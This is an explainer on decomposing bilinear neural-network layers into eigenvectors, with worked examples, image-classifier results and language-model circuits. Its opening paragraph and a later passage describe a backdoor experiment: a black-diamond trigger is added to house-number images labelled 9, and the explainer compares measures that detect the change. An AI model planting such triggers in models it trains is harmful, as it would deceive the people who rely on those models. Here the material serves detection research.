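In one test, the researchers trained a small bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to a tenth of the images and labeling all of those 9. The classifier learned to associate the diamond with 9, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. To see how well different measures detect the change, the researchers compared the similarity of checkpoints within each phase of training with the similarity across phases. The gap was 0.09 for the classifier's outputs on clean images,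 0.15 for the raw weight matrices, 0.24 for the symmetrized tensors, and 0.43 for the slice of the tensor that computes the score for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave a gap of 0.62, but this requires knowing about the diamond beforehand. These checkpoints came from a single training run, in which the order of the neurons mostly stays the same. Raw weights should do worse for networks trained separately, where that order is arbitrary.

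### When the tensor determines the neurons

The example had only one output, and this is what made the neurons so arbitrary. With many outputs, the tensor can contain enough information to recover them. Written without indices, it is

B = Σ_h p_h ⊗ w_h ⊗ v_h,

where ⊗ forms all products of the entries of the vectors. Each neuron supplies one term, and a tensor of this simple form has *rank one*. Writing a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms is a canonical polyadic, or CP, decomposition.

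For a matrix, such sums are never unique beyond rank one, unless one adds a requirement such as perpendicular vectors. Third-order tensors are different. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, explain that a CP decomposition is unique under mild conditions, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within each. The classic condition, due to Kruskal, uses the k-rank of a set of vectors. This is the largest number k such that any k of the vectors are linearly independent. In the form that Tarasov and colleagues give, a decomposition with R terms is unique if

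k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2,

where the k-ranks are those of the vectors p_h, w_h and v_h.

With 512 inputs and outputs, no k-rank can exceed 512, so the condition covers at most 767 neurons, fewer than the 2,048 in the language model above. But Kruskal's condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Borsoi and colleagues report much stronger results for almost all tensors. For a tensor with 512 entries along each side, uniqueness typically holds up to about 87,000 terms. Trained weights aren't random, so they could be among the exceptions. Even when the decomposition is unique, finding it can be very hard, because no efficient general algorithm is known.

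All of this applies to the tensor before symmetrization, which we know only if we already have W and V. The layer's function determines only the symmetrized tensor. There, each neuron's term becomes

p_h ⊗ ½(w_h v_hᵀ + v_h w_hᵀ),

and the matrix in it has rank two unless w_h and v_h are parallel. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, study sums of exactly this type, in which each term is a vector times a low-rank matrix. One of the conditions they list is easy to check. The decomposition is unique if no two of the vectors p_h are parallel and all the vectors w_h and v_h together are linearly independent. A standard eigenvalue computation then finds the terms. With 512 inputs, this covers up to 256 neurons.

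They also give a version of Kruskal's condition for such sums. It replaces the k-ranks of W and V with the largest number k such that the input vectors of any k neurons, two per neuron, are linearly independent. With 512 inputs, k is at most 256, so the condition covers at most 510 neurons, compared with 767 before symmetrization. It also requires the vectors p_h to be linearly independent. When uniqueness holds, we can recover w_h and v_h from each term, except for their scale and which is which, the same freedoms as in the table.

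None of these guarantees covers a layer with 2,048 neurons. Uniqueness may still hold at that size, because the symmetrized tensor has about 67 million independent coefficients and the neurons have only about 3.1 million weights to match them. This comparison suggests uniqueness but doesn't prove it.

A second output narrows the choice of neurons, but with only two inputs it doesn't fully determine them. Suppose the small layer also has to compute x₁² + x₂². *Generic identifiability of pairs of ternary forms* (2021) cites the classical result that two general quadratic forms in the same variables have only one decomposition into a shared set of squares, with one square per variable. Here the squares are x₁² and x₂², so the pair 5x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₁ + 5x₂ no longer works. But neurons can compute products as well as squares. A layer with the neurons x₁·x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) also produces both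 outputs, since x₁² + x₂² is twice the first neuron minus the second.

Explaining a single output direction involves only one matrix, which doesn't show which neurons produced it. Infinitely many sets of squares fit that matrix equally well, so choosing one requires an extra condition. In the example, requiring the two directions to be perpendicular leaves only x₁² and x₂², the squares that the eigenvectors give for all three layers.

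## June 2024: from an output direction to eigenvectors

In June 2024, a year after Sharkey's note, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg made the bilinear tensor easier to inspect by picking one output direction at a time, which reduces the tensor to a single matrix, and computing the eigenvectors of that matrix. Sharkey had suggested a higher-order singular value decomposition of the whole tensor. Methods of that kind usually start by flattening the tensor into a matrix, and the output directions they return may not mean anything to a person. With Pearce and colleagues' method, a researcher can choose an output direction whose meaning is already known.

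### The procedure

For a layer f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), the steps are:

1. Choose an output direction u, such as the unembedding vector of the digit 5.
2. Compute α_h = (Pᵀu)_h for every hidden neuron h. This is the dot product of u with the neuron's output direction p_h, so it measures how strongly the neuron pushes the output along u.
3. Add up the neurons' matrices with these weights: M = Σ_h α_h w_h v_hᵀ.
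4. Symmetrize the sum: Q = ½(M + Mᵀ).
5. Compute the eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of Q.
6. Read the output along u as Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².

Steps 2 and 3 work because we can move P from one side of the dot product to the other:

u·f(x) = (Pᵀu)·((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) = Σ_h α_h (w_h·x)(v_h·x) = xᵀMx.

Each term λᵢ(qᵢ·x)² is the *activation* of its eigenvector. The formulas in the June paper, like Sharkey's, cover the layer only up to the hidden neurons. The October 2024 paper, which Sharkey co-wrote, also includes P by multiplying it into the tensor, as above.

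A layer with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let the neurons compute x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and let their weights along u be 8 and 3. The first neuron has w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and the second has w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). Step 3 gives

M = 8 [ 0 1 ; 0 0 ] + 3 [ 1 −1 ; 1 −1 ] = [ 3 5 ; 3 −3 ].

Symmetrizing replaces the off-diagonal entries 5 and 3 with their average:

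Q = [ 3 4 ; 4 −3 ].

This matrix sends (2, 1) to (10, 5) and (1, −2) to (−5, 10), so its eigenvalues are 5 and −5. Both vectors have length √5. Scaling them to length one divides each square by 5, which cancels the eigenvalue, and the output is

(2x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − 2x₂)².

At x = (1, 1), the neurons compute 1 and 0, so the output is 8·1 + 3·0 = 8. The eigenvector activations are 9 and −1, which also sum to 8. At x = (2, 1), which lies along the first eigenvector, the neurons contribute 16 and 9, and the eigenvectors contribute 25 and 0.

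None of the four sums that the neurons multiply (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂) appears in the result. The eigenvectors describe the combined effect of the two neurons on this output. A different u would weight the same neurons differently and give different eigenvectors.

### Why the matrix has to be symmetric

Step 4 changes the matrix but not the function. To see this, split M into its symmetric part Q and the remainder A = ½(M − Mᵀ), which is antisymmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The value xᵀAx is a single number, so it equals its own transpose:

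xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx.

A's contribution equals its own negative, so it is zero for every input. In the example, A is [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ], and its two nonzero entries contribute x₁x₂ − x₂x₁ = 0.

Dropping A changes the eigenvectors. The unsymmetrized matrix M in the example has eigenvalues ±√24, or about ±4.9, and its eigenvectors meet at an angle of 78 degrees instead of 90. If we put them into the formula in step 6, the output at (1, 1) is 7.68 instead of 8.

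It can get worse. Suppose we swap w and v in the first neuron, so that it computes x₂x₁ instead of x₁x₂. The layer's function is the same, but now

M = [ 3 −3 ; 11 −3 ],

and the eigenvalues of this matrix are imaginary, ±√24·i. The eigenvalues of M therefore depend on an arbitrary labeling of the weights. Both versions of M have the same symmetric part, so Q depends only on what the layer computes.

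Q has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, so there are no cross terms. The coefficient of a term combining two different eigenvectors qᵢ and qⱼ would be qᵢᵀQqⱼ = λⱼ(qᵢ·qⱼ), which is zero. In the words of the June paper, an eigenvector "only interacts with itself".

Later papers, such as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), assume the symmetric form from the start. Nema, Sharma and colleagues also do so in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026), where they build Q from the neurons in the same way but use it to study training. They derive that the perpendicular components of Q grow or shrink independently as the layer learns, which would make it possible to remove one component without disturbing the rest. The derivation assumes small initial weights and a loss that compares Q directly with a target matrix.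 The result is an idealization because ordinary training compares outputs on data instead.

### Cost and the number of eigenvectors

The calculation takes little compute for a single output direction. In the language model with 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden neurons per layer, computing M takes about 540 million multiplications, about as many as running the layer on 170 tokens. The eigendecomposition needs a small multiple of 512³, or 134 million. Each further output direction needs its own matrix and decomposition. This is easy for ten digits, but a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens takes much more computation, and someone then has to examine the results.

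Each neuron's symmetrized matrix has rank at most two, so Q has rank at most 2H in a layer with H hidden neurons. By a standard result, the rank of a symmetric matrix equals its number of nonzero eigenvalues (*Practical Topics in Optimization*, 2025), so at most 2H eigenvectors contribute to the output.

Another way to get the factor of two is to write each product as a difference of squares. With l = w_h·x and r = v_h·x,

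4lr = (l + r)² − (l − r)².

*Bilinear*, a documentation page for software that analyzes these layers, uses this identity to convert a bilinear layer into one with twice as many hidden neurons, each of which squares a single number. The 2H squares are usually not the eigenvector terms, because directions from different neurons need not be perpendicular.

For the language model, the bound of 4,096 is far above the 512 inputs and has no effect. It matters only when a layer has fewer than half as many neurons as inputs, or when only a few neurons write along u. In those cases there is also a faster calculation. *The low-rank eigenvalue problem* (Nakatsukasa, 2019) uses the fact that the matrix products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. We can write Q as AB, where the columns of A are the vectors w_h and v_h. BA then has only 2H rows and columns, and if y is an eigenvector of BA with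 a nonzero eigenvalue, Ay is an eigenvector of Q. For a single neuron, BA is a two-by-two matrix regardless of the number of inputs.

### The eigenvectors of one neuron

The single neuron is simple enough to solve directly. Let ŵ and v̂ be w and v scaled to length one, and let θ be the angle between them. The neuron's interaction matrix is

Q = ½|w||v| (ŵv̂ᵀ + v̂ŵᵀ).

Multiplying it by the sum and the difference of the two unit vectors gives

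Q(ŵ + v̂) = ½|w||v| (cos θ + 1)(ŵ + v̂),

Q(ŵ − v̂) = ½|w||v| (cos θ − 1)(ŵ − v̂).

So the sum and the difference are the eigenvectors. Since |w||v| cos θ = w·v, the eigenvalues are

λ = ½(w·v ± |w||v|).

Alfakih (2016), in *On Yielding and Jointly Yielding Entries of Euclidean Distance Matrices*, proves the same eigenvalue formula without the factor of ½, for a purpose unrelated to neural networks. Every direction perpendicular to both w and v has eigenvalue zero. Unless w and v are parallel, |w·v| is smaller than |w||v|, so one of the two remaining eigenvalues is positive and the other is negative. The table gives these two eigenvalues for a neuron with |w||v| = 1.

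| Angle between w and v | Eigenvalue for ŵ + v̂ | Eigenvalue for ŵ − v̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | – |
| 60° | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 180° | – | −1 |

(At 0° the difference of the unit vectors is zero and at 180° the sum is, so only one eigenvector is left.)

One neuron can also compute the function from the worked example, since

3x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 3x₂² = (3x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂).

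Here w = (3, −1) and v = (1, 3) are perpendicular and have length √10, so the formula gives the eigenvalues ±5 again. Their sum is (4, 2) and their difference is (2, −4), which are the eigenvectors we found before.

The original pair of neurons, by contrast, shows that we can't get the eigenvectors of a layer by decomposing its neurons separately and collecting the results. With output weights included, the neuron x₁x₂ has eigenvalues ±4 along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the neuron (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂² has eigenvalues ±3 along the coordinate axes. The combined matrix has an eigenvector (2, 1), which lies between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its eigenvalue is 5 rather than 3, 4 or their sum.

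### What an AND looks like

Multiplying two features is the natural way for a bilinear layer to compute an AND. Suppose that the input contains two perpendicular features d₁ and d₂ in amounts a₁ and a₂, each either 0 or 1, and that the output along u is their product. This is the 90-degree case in the table, so the eigenvectors are (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½:

a₁a₂ = ¼(a₁ + a₂)² − ¼(a₁ − a₂)².

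| a₁ | a₂ | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each eigenvector mixes the two features, so one has to read both eigenvectors together to recognize the AND. A feature that is active by itself has no effect on the output, because the negative eigenvector cancels the positive one's contribution. From the positive eigenvector alone, one might conclude that either feature raises the output. If these are the only eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, we can recover the features by factoring the difference of squares. In the worked example, (2x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − 2x₂)² = (3x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂).

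Pearce and colleagues found an approximate version of this in a six-layer language model they trained on children's stories. One output feature, taken from a sparse autoencoder, makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation such as "not". Two groups of input features produce it. One group responds to negations, and the other would by itself make negative words more likely. Features from different groups interact strongly, but each feature's interaction with itself is negligible, so the output feature needs both groups. Two of the interaction matrix's eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are far from the rest. A sentiment feature activates both of their eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, whereas adding a negation strongly activates the one with the positive eigenvalue.

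The two eigenvalues are nearly equal in size, as expected for a product of two nearly perpendicular directions. If they came from a single product, the formula would put the angle between its factors at about 92 degrees. The match is only approximate because the matrix also has many smaller eigenvalues. The circuit illustrates an AND in a trained model well, but Pearce and colleagues state that they cherry-picked it, so it doesn't show how often language models compute things this way.

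### Biases

The procedure also covers a layer with biases, P((Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c)), once we append a fixed 1 to the input. With b_h appended to w_h and c_h to v_h, it gives a matrix with one more row and column:

Q′ = [ Q ℓ/2 ; ℓᵀ/2 k ].

The output along u is then xᵀQx + ℓ·x + k, with

ℓ = Σ_h α_h (c_h w_h + b_h v_h) and k = Σ_h α_h b_h c_h.

In a standard layer, a bias only shifts a neuron's input by a constant. In a bilinear layer, it also adds a linear term to the output, because the bias in one factor multiplies the weighted input in the other.

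For the worked example, suppose biases change the neurons to (x₁ + 0.4)(x₂ + 0.2) and (x₁ + x₂ + 0.6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). The output gains the linear part 4x₁ + 2x₂ and the constant 1, and the matrix becomes

Q′ = [ 3 4 2 ; 4 −3 1 ; 2 1 1 ].

Its eigenvalues are 6, −5 and 0, and the output is

(2x₁ + x₂ + 1)² − (x₁ − 2x₂)².

The extra coordinate of an eigenvector thus acts as an offset added before squaring. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both gave 8 without biases but now give 15 and 3, so an input and its negative can produce different outputs.

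The eigenvectors of Q′ are perpendicular when we include the extra coordinate, but the parts that multiply the real inputs need not be. We can instead decompose Q alone and keep the linear part separate, as Berkes and Wiskott did for their learned functions.

Most of the 2024 models have no biases. Pearce and colleagues left them out for simplicity and found that this didn't hurt performance. A layer without biases can only approximate a linear relation with a quadratic one, which was a problem for some toy tasks but not for the real ones they tried. The exception among their image experiments was a classifier that decided whether an image was similar enough to a target, which needed a threshold and benefited greatly from biases. They also report that training often fails to use biases even when the layer has them. But the software described in *Bilinear* stores the bias as the first coordinate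 because it is often the most important one.

### The image models of 2024

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on two standard datasets of grayscale images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.

The basic model has three parts. An embedding matrix E maps the 784 pixels to a shorter vector, which has 300 numbers in most of the June experiments. A bilinear layer follows, with 300 hidden neurons in the June version. The classification head, a final matrix, then computes one score per class. The models the researchers present have no biases or normalization layers, so each score is exactly a quadratic form in the pixels. For each class, they took its unembedding vector as u and computed a separate set of eigenvectors.

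An eigenvector qᵢ has 300 entries that mean nothing to a person. But its dot product with an embedded image z is

qᵢ·(Ez) = (Eᵀqᵢ)·z,

and Eᵀqᵢ has one number per pixel, so we can display it as a picture. The interaction matrix itself is much harder to look at. In the pixel basis it has 784 rows and 784 columns, and Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, give this as a reason for using eigenvectors. (The vectors qᵢ are perpendicular, but the pictures in general are not, since E can distort angles.)

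The pictures use blue for positive pixels and red for negative ones. The activation squares the dot product, so an image can produce a large activation by overlapping mostly with either the blue regions or the red ones. An image that covers both equally produces almost none.

Many of the pictures are easy to recognize. In the June paper, the top positive eigenvectors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resemble the whole digit, and those for 4 and 5 emphasize parts of it. The clothing eigenvectors concentrate on particular places, such as the neck and sleeves of shirts and coats or the gap between trouser legs. The October paper describes them as detectors for edges at specific locations. They depend on the contrast between blue and red regions. An edge puts bright pixels on only one of the two colors, whereas a uniform patch covers both, so its contributions cancel.

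The June paper chooses which eigenvectors to show by sorting them by average activation on real images rather than by eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues point out that this favors more complete digits, since these overlap more with the inputs. However, they add that the eigenvector with the highest average activation often has the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

The October paper shows the four most important positive and negative eigenvectors for the digit 5. The first two positive ones detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and resemble the striped filters neuroscientists use for the visual cortex. The next two detect the bottom part of the digit. The negative ones are less intuitive, but they generally correspond to signs that the digit isn't a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where the horizontal stroke should be. For the digit 4, the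 first negative eigenvector contains a pattern that would most likely turn the digit into a 9 if it were present.

The digit 1 shows why the eigenvector pictures should be read together. The three images that most strongly activate its first positive eigenvector are all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect the first negative eigenvector to cancel this response, because it responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which appear in 4s but not in 1s. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector might conclude that the model confuses the two digits. The other positive eigenvectors look like 1s at different slants.

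### How training affects the pictures

The clean pictures come from models trained with random noise added to the input of every layer and with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Without either, the eigenvectors are grainy and have large values near the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely on. The noise removed the large values at the edge and much of the grain, and noise alone raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay made the pictures smoother still but lowered accuracy slightly, so the model with both was about as accurate as the one with neither.

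The method also works on the models with grainy pictures, since the decomposition is still exact and the values at the edge are really in the weights. In October, Pearce and colleagues used the patterns in these eigenvectors to build masks that changed only the rarely used outer pixels. The masks caused an unregularized model to misclassify digits, so the pictures had shown a real weakness. Still, eigenvectors can be much easier to interpret in one model than in another with the same accuracy.

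When the researchers shifted the training images by up to 7 pixels in each direction, several eigenvectors contained the same pattern at different positions, much like the shifted copies of one filter in Rajan and Bialek's example. Rotating the images made the patterns broader. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had little effect on the patterns.

### Explaining a single prediction

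The eigenvectors come from the weights alone, but one can also use them to examine how the model handled a particular image by computing and comparing the activations for each class. The October paper does this for two test images.

One example is a badly drawn 5 that the model classified correctly. Its positive activations are about equally strong for 5, 6 and 8, since the drawing partly resembles all three. The model chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors lower the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5. The pictures of the positive eigenvectors alone would not have explained this result.

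The other image is a 2 that the model misclassified as a 7. The model recognizes a 2 mainly by the line at the bottom and the curve at the top, which are both only partly present in this drawing. The top stroke is fairly horizontal and the long stroke is fairly upright, so the image activates the leading eigenvector for 7 more strongly than the ones for 2. The negative eigenvectors make little difference here.

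## Choosing the output direction

A bilinear layer has a separate set of eigenvectors for each output direction u, and each set describes only how the output along that u depends on the input. Nema and colleagues accordingly call the interaction matrix Q a "task-specific interaction operator". Reversing u reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, and doubling u doubles them all, so eigenvalues for different output directions are comparable only if the directions' lengths are on the same scale. Adding two output directions adds their interaction matrices, but the sum usually has eigenvectors that neither matrix has.

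The analyst therefore has to choose the output direction u before there is an interaction matrix to interpret. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from unembedding vectors, sparse autoencoders, the eigenvectors of a later layer, and the bilinear tensor.

### Logits and differences between logits

For the digit pictures, u was the unembedding vector of one class at a time. This is the obvious choice, but it leaves part of Q arbitrary. A classifier turns its logits z_c into probabilities with the softmax function,

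p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If we add the same number s to every logit, the numerator and denominator of the softmax both gain a factor of exp(s), which cancels. The number can be different for each input, so it can be a quadratic form, s = xᵀSx. In a classifier with logits xᵀQ_c x, we can therefore add the same symmetric matrix S to every class's interaction matrix Q_c without changing any prediction.

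Suppose a classifier with two inputs has the logits 3x₁² for class A and 3x₂² for class B. Adding 4x₁x₂ to both logits changes the eigenvectors of their interaction matrices.

| | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 along (1, 0) | 3 along (0, 1) | 3 along (1, 0), −3 along (0, 1) |
| With 4x₁x₂ added | 4 along (2, 1), −1 along (1, −2) | 4 along (1, 2), −1 along (2, −1) | 3 along (1, 0), −3 along (0, 1) |

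Class A's matrix now has a negative eigenvalue, and neither of its eigenvectors lies along the first axis. The two classifiers still give the same probabilities for every input.

The last column stays the same because S cancels in the subtraction. The difference between two logits is also the logarithm of the odds between the classes:

ln(p_A/p_B) = z_A − z_B = xᵀ(Q_A − Q_B)x.

The left side depends only on the probabilities, and a quadratic form has only one symmetric matrix, so the model's predictions completely determine Q_A − Q_B but not Q_A itself. This makes differences the safer choice. For the 2 that the digit model misread as a 7, for example, we would decompose the matrix for 7 minus the matrix for 2. Any other weighted sum of the classes' matrices is just as safe if the weights add up to zero, because S then cancels. One such sum is the matrix for one digit minus the mean of all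 ten matrices, which shows what favors that digit over the average digit.

The 2024 digit pictures come from single logits, so they could contain a part common to all classes, though the training process gives some reason to think this part is small. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the unembedding vector of class c is (p_c − y_c)f(x), where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both p and y sum to one over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the mean of the unembedding vectors, and weight decay shrinks it. If the mean is zero, the interaction matrices of all the classes also sum to zero. However, Pearce and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so this argument holds only roughly for their models. Subtracting the mean matrix takes little compute and removes any common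 part that remains.

The same caution applies to comparing networks class by class. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a house-number classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, and later removed the 9s from the training data and put them back. They measured the similarity of each class's slice of the tensor separately, which let them identify the digits whose scores had changed. But adding the same weights to all ten slices would affect the similarity measured for every class without changing any predictions.

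### A hidden rule in a binary classifier

With only two classes, the difference between the logits is the only output direction that matters. Pearce and colleagues used this direction in a task where they could compare the eigenvectors with a known answer. The task comes from a 2023 challenge by Stephen Casper, who used a secret rule to label about half of the MNIST images 1 and the rest 0. He trained a small convolutional network on the labels and invited others to work out the rule from the network. His hints included one picture, a handwritten 1.

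Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found the rule after a fairly long investigation. They too began with the difference between the logits. They plotted the activity of the network's last 200 neurons in two dimensions, and the images fell along the two arms of a V. They then generated the input that most activated each neuron, noticed that many of these inputs looked like a 1 or the negative of a 1, and arrived at a formula by trial and error. The formula subtracts 0.5 from every pixel of the hint picture, then takes the dot product s of the result with the image. The label is 0 if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise. This formula agrees with the network on 96.2% of images.

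An image gets the label 1, then, if it is similar enough either to the hint picture or to its negative. We can write the condition as a single inequality:

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5².

The left side is the square of a dot product plus an offset, and the right side is a constant. A bilinear layer with biases can compute this with one large eigenvalue and a threshold.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the task, since their method doesn't work on the original network, and decomposed the matrix for "True" minus "False". They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or near zero. In a plot of its eigenvector, the blue region matches the target and the red region matches its complement. Because the dot product is squared, an image close to either one produces a large activation, while an image that overlaps both produces a smaller one. The learned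 bias provides the negative threshold. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seem to fit peculiarities of the training images, one of them by penalizing diagonal shapes, and they disappear with stronger regularization.

The test favored the method because the hidden rule is close to a single square, which is what one eigenvector computes, and because the solution was already public. Even so, one eigendecomposition replaced most of the work of finding the rule, without using the dataset or the hint.

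### "Swim" and other verbs

In a language model, the choice of what to subtract also changes what the eigenvectors explain. Pearce and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on children's stories and examined the token "swim". When they used its unembedding vector alone, several eigenvectors responded to grammar. One detected the phrase "love to", which almost any verb could follow. Another, with a negative eigenvalue, detected "let's" where the next token completes the contraction and no verb would fit.

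They then subtracted the average unembedding vector of nine other verbs: run, climb, eat, see, smell, walk, fly, sit and sleep. The weights in this combination add up to zero, so a matrix common to all the tokens cancels out. More importantly, the new direction can be used to study why the model would predict "swim" rather than another verb. The eigenvectors became more specific. One positive eigenvector responds to aquatic animals as the subject of the sentence. A negative one responds to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

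Even after the subtraction, the top positive eigenvector still responds to "love to", and also to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" can begin "swimsuit". Both responses depend on a wider context of being at a pool or near water, but Pearce and colleagues still consider the eigenvector somewhat polysemantic.

The strongest negative eigenvector lowers the score for "swim" when the context is full of words related to swimming, which seems odd at first. The researchers saw the same pattern for other tokens. In a transformer, the MLP layer's output is added to its input, which already carries simple word associations from the embedding and the attention layer. Pearce and colleagues suspect that the negative eigenvector cancels these crude predictions so that the MLP layer can replace them with better ones. Because the MLP layer supplies only part of a token's logit, the token's interaction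 matrix describes only that part of the prediction.

These eigenvectors can't be displayed as images, so the researchers interpreted each one by finding the passages of text that activate it most. These descriptions depend on data, even though the eigenvectors are computed from the weights alone.

For some purposes we don't need eigenvectors. In a one-layer model, we can read the interaction matrix for an output token entry by entry. Each entry pairs an earlier token, as passed on by an attention head, with the current token. Pearce and colleagues did this for the quotation mark and found that, for one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest entries paired a verb of speaking, such as "shouted", with a comma or colon. This method works well for a narrow pattern but doesn't describe what the layer does overall.

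### Directions from sparse autoencoders

In a deeper model, a middle layer doesn't output logits, and unembedding vectors may be a poor guide to how later layers use its output. For these layers, Pearce and colleagues took u from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have two vectors for each feature. The dot product of an activation with the *encoder* vector measures how strongly the feature is present, and the SAE adds the *decoder* vector when it rebuilds the activation. With the encoder vector as u, the quadratic form xᵀQx equals the feature's measured strength. The feature may still be inactive, because these SAEs keep only the 30 strongest features for each token and set the others to zero.

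The most detailed example is the negation circuit described earlier, in which an AND of negation and negative sentiment makes positive words more likely. Pearce and colleagues call its output feature *not-good*. The same layer has a *not-bad* feature that makes words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad" more likely after a negation. The two decoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. If they were exact opposites, u and −u, their interaction matrices would have the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues of opposite sign, and one decomposition would explain both features.

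To find the inputs that matter, the researchers trained another SAE on the vectors entering the MLP layer and computed dₘᵀQdₙ for pairs of its features. Besides the features for negation and negative sentiment, they found one that responds mainly to positive words. Its interaction with the negation feature has the opposite sign, so it lowers the activation of *not-good*. The interactions in this circuit are much larger than the standard deviation across all pairs of different features, which is 0.004.

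Pearce and colleagues plotted the input features by their cosine similarity with the circuit's two main eigenvectors, which have eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. The sentiment and negation features formed separate clusters. They also plotted two directions that don't come from an SAE. The difference between the unembedding vectors for "bad" and "good" fell in the sentiment cluster, and the layer's actual input for the word "not" at the start of a text fell in the negation cluster. This suggests that the clusters aren't just products of the SAE.

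The researchers approximated the activation of *not-good* using only these two eigenvectors. The correlation with the true activation was 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Even after the best linear rescaling, the two eigenvectors therefore leave about 42% of the variance on active inputs unexplained (1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42). The AND is the main part of the mechanism but not all of it. Two eigenvectors did about as well for most of the other SAE features they tested, so the hand-picked circuit isn't unusual in this respect.

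Taking u from an SAE makes the analysis depend on data again. Once u is fixed, Q and its eigenvectors still come from the weights and cover every possible input. But if a mechanism writes along a direction that never appeared in the SAE's training data, none of the SAE's directions will reveal it. If the mechanism writes along a direction already being examined, Q includes its weights even if the data never trigger it. The black diamond in Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' house-number classifier was such a case because it raised the score for 9, an output that anyone would have examined.

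The length of the SAE's training also matters. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of a larger model, each for twice as long as the one before. From the first to the last, reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation between features and their two-eigenvector approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The layer's weights didn't change, so if a feature seems to need many eigenvectors, the cause may be the SAE that supplied u.

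### Working backward through several layers

The eigenvectors of one layer can also serve as output directions for the layer before it. Take two bilinear layers with nothing else between them, f₁ followed by f₂. For an unembedding vector u, the decomposition of the second layer gives

u·f₂(f₁(x)) = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ·f₁(x))².

Each qᵢ is a direction in the output space of the first layer, so qᵢ·f₁(x) is a quadratic form in x. It has its own interaction matrix, with eigenvalues μᵢⱼ and eigenvectors rᵢⱼ. Substituting these gives

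u·f₂(f₁(x)) = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (rᵢⱼ·x)²)².

Pearce and colleagues draw this as a tree, with u at the root and the first layer's eigenvectors as the leaves. Two leaves on the same branch don't interact in the first layer, but the outer square multiplies them together in the second layer.

In a two-layer MNIST model, the second layer typically has one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative eigenvalue for each digit. The corresponding eigenvectors serve as output directions for the first layer. For the digit 6, the direction with the positive eigenvalue gives first-layer eigenvectors that include sharp lines specific to a 6, with positive eigenvalues, and vague shapes unlike a 6, with negative eigenvalues. The direction with the negative eigenvalue gives sharp lines that don't belong to a 6 and vague shapes that resemble one. Other digits have the same pattern.

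Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the model reject near misses. A drawing that only roughly resembles a 6 matches the vague 6-like shapes under the negative branch, which lowers the logit for 6, but it doesn't match the sharp lines under the positive branch. A true 6 matches the sharp lines strongly enough to outweigh this reduction. The formula could also let the model reject a drawing that looks nothing like a 6. Because the inner sum is squared, vague non-6 shapes under the positive branch raise the logit for 6, while sharp non-6 lines under the negative branch lower it. The overall effect should be to lower the logit if sharp matches are stronger than vague ones. The researchers present their account as a hypothesis.

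The tree grows too quickly for large models. With 300 dimensions, each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer and 90,000 in the first, and a third layer would bring the total to 27 million. Keeping only the branches with large eigenvalues would help, but Pearce and colleagues doubt that the procedure will be useful by itself for very large models or models with attention. They see it mainly as a theoretical tool for networks made only of MLP layers.

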